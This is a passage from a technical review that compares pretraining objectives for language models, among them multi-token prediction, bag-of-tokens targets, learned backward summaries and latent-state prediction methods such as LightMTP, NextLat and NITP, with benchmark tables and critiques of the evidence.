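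Mahajan and colleagues also tested the premise behind all these methods. In models with 8 billion parameters, they trained the extra head to predict either one exact token from a random position in the window or the bag. With a 12-token window, training on the bag gave higher scores on all six tests, including 69.9% against 62.1% on GSM8K. Scores from training on exact tokens got worse as the window grew, with GSM8K falling to 59.8% at 32 tokens. This is the most direct evidence that training on exact tokens is a problem at long range. But the bag also covers every token in the window, so part of its advantage may come from a less noisy target rather than from ignoring order.

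Extending the bag's window from 12 tokens to 100 raised accuracy on GSM8K to 71.4% but lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 73.7% to 66.2%.

Their main method uses a learned summary. A second language model reads the text backward, predicting each token from those that follow it. To predict "New", for example, it reads "yesterday" and then "York". With $r$ for the backward model's hidden state and $A$ for the extra head's output, the loss is the squared distance between them:

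$$\big\|A(x_{\le t}) - r(x_{\ge t+2})\big\|^2$$

The backward model learns to keep whatever helps it predict "New", so its state should leave out much of the irrelevant text. Results on an artificial task support this. Each sequence contained several unrelated families of nodes, and in each family the children came before their parent. The bag sped up learning only when there were six or fewer families, while the learned summary helped at every number tested, up to ten.

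The main comparison used 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Both MTP baselines predicted only one extra token. The first two rows show next-token loss in nats on two held-out datasets. The other rows show percentages, with 16 attempts per problem for mathematics and code.

| Measure | NTP | Parallel head | DeepSeek-style | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, Dolci-Think | 1.354 | 1.360 | 1.357 | 1.363 |
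| Loss, Dolmino | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.937 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

The learned summary matched or beat the parallel head on all six tests, even though it did not protect next-token prediction. It raised the next-token loss by 0.010 nats on one dataset and 0.004 on the other, while the parallel head raised it by 0.007 and 0.006. The DeepSeek-style model had a lower loss than the summary model on both datasets. Every model trained on future targets picked the correct next token slightly more often than NTP did, so the higher losses must come from the probabilities the models assigned, not from worse top choices.

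At 3 billion parameters the ranking changed, and the DeepSeek-style model did best on four of the six tests. The summary beat the parallel head by 2.5 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 1.6 on HumanEval+. Mahajan and colleagues report averages over three seeds, but their standard errors for next-token loss are all zero at the reported precision. The seeds therefore seem to have varied only the evaluation, in which case the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

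The backward model is as large as the main one and trains for as long, so the method roughly doubles the computation. Mahajan and colleagues consider this reasonable because good training text is now scarcer than computing power. They didn't test whether a larger NTP model, or more passes over the text, would have done as well with the same computation.

### Predicting the model's own later states

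*LightMTP* avoids the second model by taking its targets from the model in training. Write $h^{l}_t$ for the state at position $t$ after layer $l$. In the 24-layer models, a small two-layer network $g$ reads the final state and predicts the layer-16 state $k$ places later. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = 1 - \cos\!\big(g(h^{24}_t),\ \text{sg}(h^{16}_{t+k})\big)$$

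One version predicts only the state at distance $k$. The other predicts all the states at distances 1 to $k$ and sums their losses. The extra networks have 4.7 million and 11.8 million parameters, compared with 85 to 151 million for the three MTP designs in the same study. Training took 4% to 7% longer than with NTP, while training with MTP took more than 50% longer.

The future is still uncertain with a latent target. In the two-city example, the state two places after "to" follows "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, so the best prediction points midway between the two states. If they were at right angles, the loss would be 0.29 whichever city followed. But both states represent the name of a city that someone has just flown to, so they are probably closer than that, which makes the loss smaller. A latent target therefore rewards predicting what the continuations have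 in common, whereas an exact target treats "York" and "Angeles" as unrelated.

The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the training step from directly moving the target toward the prediction. Without it, the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to make the states at all positions alike, since a constant is trivial to predict. The states could still become alike with the stop-gradient, because the same trunk produces both the predictions and the targets, so updating its parameters changes both. The next-token loss counteracts this, because a model needs different states to predict different tokens.

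The researchers also tried to prevent collapse by penalizing the length of the average state. Each state is scaled to length 1, so the average has length 1 if all the states are identical and is close to 0 if they point in many directions. This is the penalty that made later tokens easier to read from the hidden state but raised perplexity. The method worked without it, so the next-token loss seems to have been enough to prevent collapse.

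The table compares both versions with NTP and with linear heads, the MTP design that did best in the study. It also includes the study's own version of the learned summary. Perplexities are for $k = 4$. The Countdown column gives each method's best result over the horizons tested, and MBPP scores are pass@5 after fine-tuning.

| Training | Byte-level perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Countdown (%) | MBPP (%) |
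|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 1.683 | 16.00 | 46.4 ± 1.4 | 11.4 ± 1.2 |
| Linear heads | 1.698 | 18.13 | 58.9 ± 1.2 | 16.4 ± 0.5 |
| One later state | 1.684 | 16.28 | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 12.6 ± 1.6 |
| All states up to $k$ | 1.683 | 16.35 | 56.1 ± 1.4 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Learned summary | 1.685 | 15.57 | 34.9 ± 15.5 | 15.6 ± 1.1 |

Predicting all the states up to $k$ left byte-level perplexity unchanged, and the fine-tuned model did as well on MBPP as the one with linear heads after training on about 16% less text. On GSM8K, both latent versions scored about two points above next-token prediction, a difference within the spread between seeds.

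In the Countdown experiment, the network that predicted later states had 1.2 million parameters. That matches the study's 12-layer models, which have about 0.29 billion parameters, not the 24-layer models that produced the perplexity figures. The best Countdown scores also used $k = 8$. So the unchanged perplexity and the ten-point gain apparently come from models with different sizes and horizons, and no single model shows both.

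The learned summary was unstable on Countdown. Its three runs ended at 39.2%, 17.7% and 47.7% accuracy, and in two of them accuracy fell late in training. Even the best run barely beat NTP. The researchers had simplified the method, using a smaller head and cosine similarity instead of squared distance, so the original may not have this problem. Mahajan and colleagues report no such instability in their large models, but they don't appear to have repeated the pretraining.

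NextLat, Teoh and colleagues' method for next-latent prediction, also uses the model's own later states as targets, with a stop-gradient, but it gives its predictor the words in between. From the state after "to" and the word "New", the predictor has to produce the state after "New", and it repeats this step to go further ahead. It never has to predict the city, so an unpredictable word adds no noise. But it has no access to the earlier text, so the state after "to" must contain everything else required to produce the next state. NextLat therefore trains a state to be a complete summary of the past, rather than to anticipate the future as LightMTP does.

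### How much of the gain comes from looking ahead?

Some of the benefit of latent targets may not depend on distant tokens. On Countdown, predicting the state one position ahead raised accuracy from 46.4% to between 50% and 51%, about two fifths of the largest gain from latent targets.

*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a target of this kind in larger models. The models predict an early-layer state of the next token, but not of later tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model with 9 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, the average score on 13 tests rose from 40.3% to 42.9%. The extra loss added about 2% to training computation, and in a 3-billion-parameter model it left next-token loss on held-out text unchanged. The researchers argue that cross-entropy leaves much of the hidden state unconstrained and that a vector target gives it more structure. They didn't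 compare the method with MTP in their main experiments.

They also show that a low latent loss can be misleading. When they trained the final state to match the early-layer state at the same position, the loss fell to about 0.03, but the average on five tests dropped to 18.8%, below the 21.1% for NTP. The model had an easy way to reduce the extra loss without learning anything useful. Predicting the next position's state instead gave 23.6%.

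Coarse targets can also be temporary. In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) begin training with bags of neighboring tokens. The model reads the average embedding of each bag and predicts which tokens are in the next bag, regardless of order. Training later switches to ordinary next-token prediction. With 3 billion parameters and equal computation, the final next-token loss was 2.676, compared with 2.808 for ordinary training. Most of that gain probably comes from reading more tokens with the same computation, 105 billion instead of 42 billion. Ordinary training on 105 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.640, but took two and a half times the computation.

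In a smaller experiment, Peng and colleagues separated the effect of the target from that of reading speed. They kept the input as single tokens and changed only the target, to a bag of four tokens for the first half of training. The final next-token loss was still lower than with ordinary training on the same amount of text. Aynetdinov and Akbik's reverse curriculum, which used exact tokens as targets, also ended in ordinary training but had worse final next-token accuracy than NTP. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to the coarser target alone.

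### Is it a better trade?

There is fairly good evidence that coarser targets reduce next-token accuracy less in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. LightMTP avoided the rise in perplexity that all three MTP designs caused, and it kept most or all of the gain on code and puzzles. But the study gave every method a weight of λ = 1. DeepSeek used 0.3 and then 0.1, and its next-token loss didn't measurably rise. None of these studies compares a coarse target with exact tokens at a weight that low, so a developer could perhaps avoid much of the rise in perplexity by reducing λ instead.

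The evidence that coarser targets do less harm to next-token accuracy is weaker at 7 or 8 billion parameters, where predicting exact tokens does little harm to begin with. In Mahajan and colleagues' models, predicting one extra token raised the next-token loss by less than 0.01 nats, and the learned summary did no better. The summary improved what the model could generate at about the same next-token loss. At 7 billion parameters, TOP kept its lead on general tests but not on MATH or HumanEval, and its models were trained on only about 15 tokens per parameter. LightMTP hasn't been tested at this scale, so its central result might not carry over.

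Most of these methods also lose the ability to draft tokens. A bag of tokens has no order, and the heads that predict vectors don't output tokens. TOP ranks tokens, so Zuhri and colleagues tried using the ranking as a draft. On code, their 7-billion-parameter model produced 1.53 accepted tokens per pass, compared with 2.46 for parallel heads and 2.92 for DeepSeek-style modules. A ranking lists each token only once, so it can't draft a phrase that repeats a token.

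A developer can still train a separate drafter afterward, but that adds a training stage that DeepSeek-style modules don't need. A coarse target is therefore worth using only if it improves the text, whereas predicting exact tokens can be worthwhile for the speedup alone.
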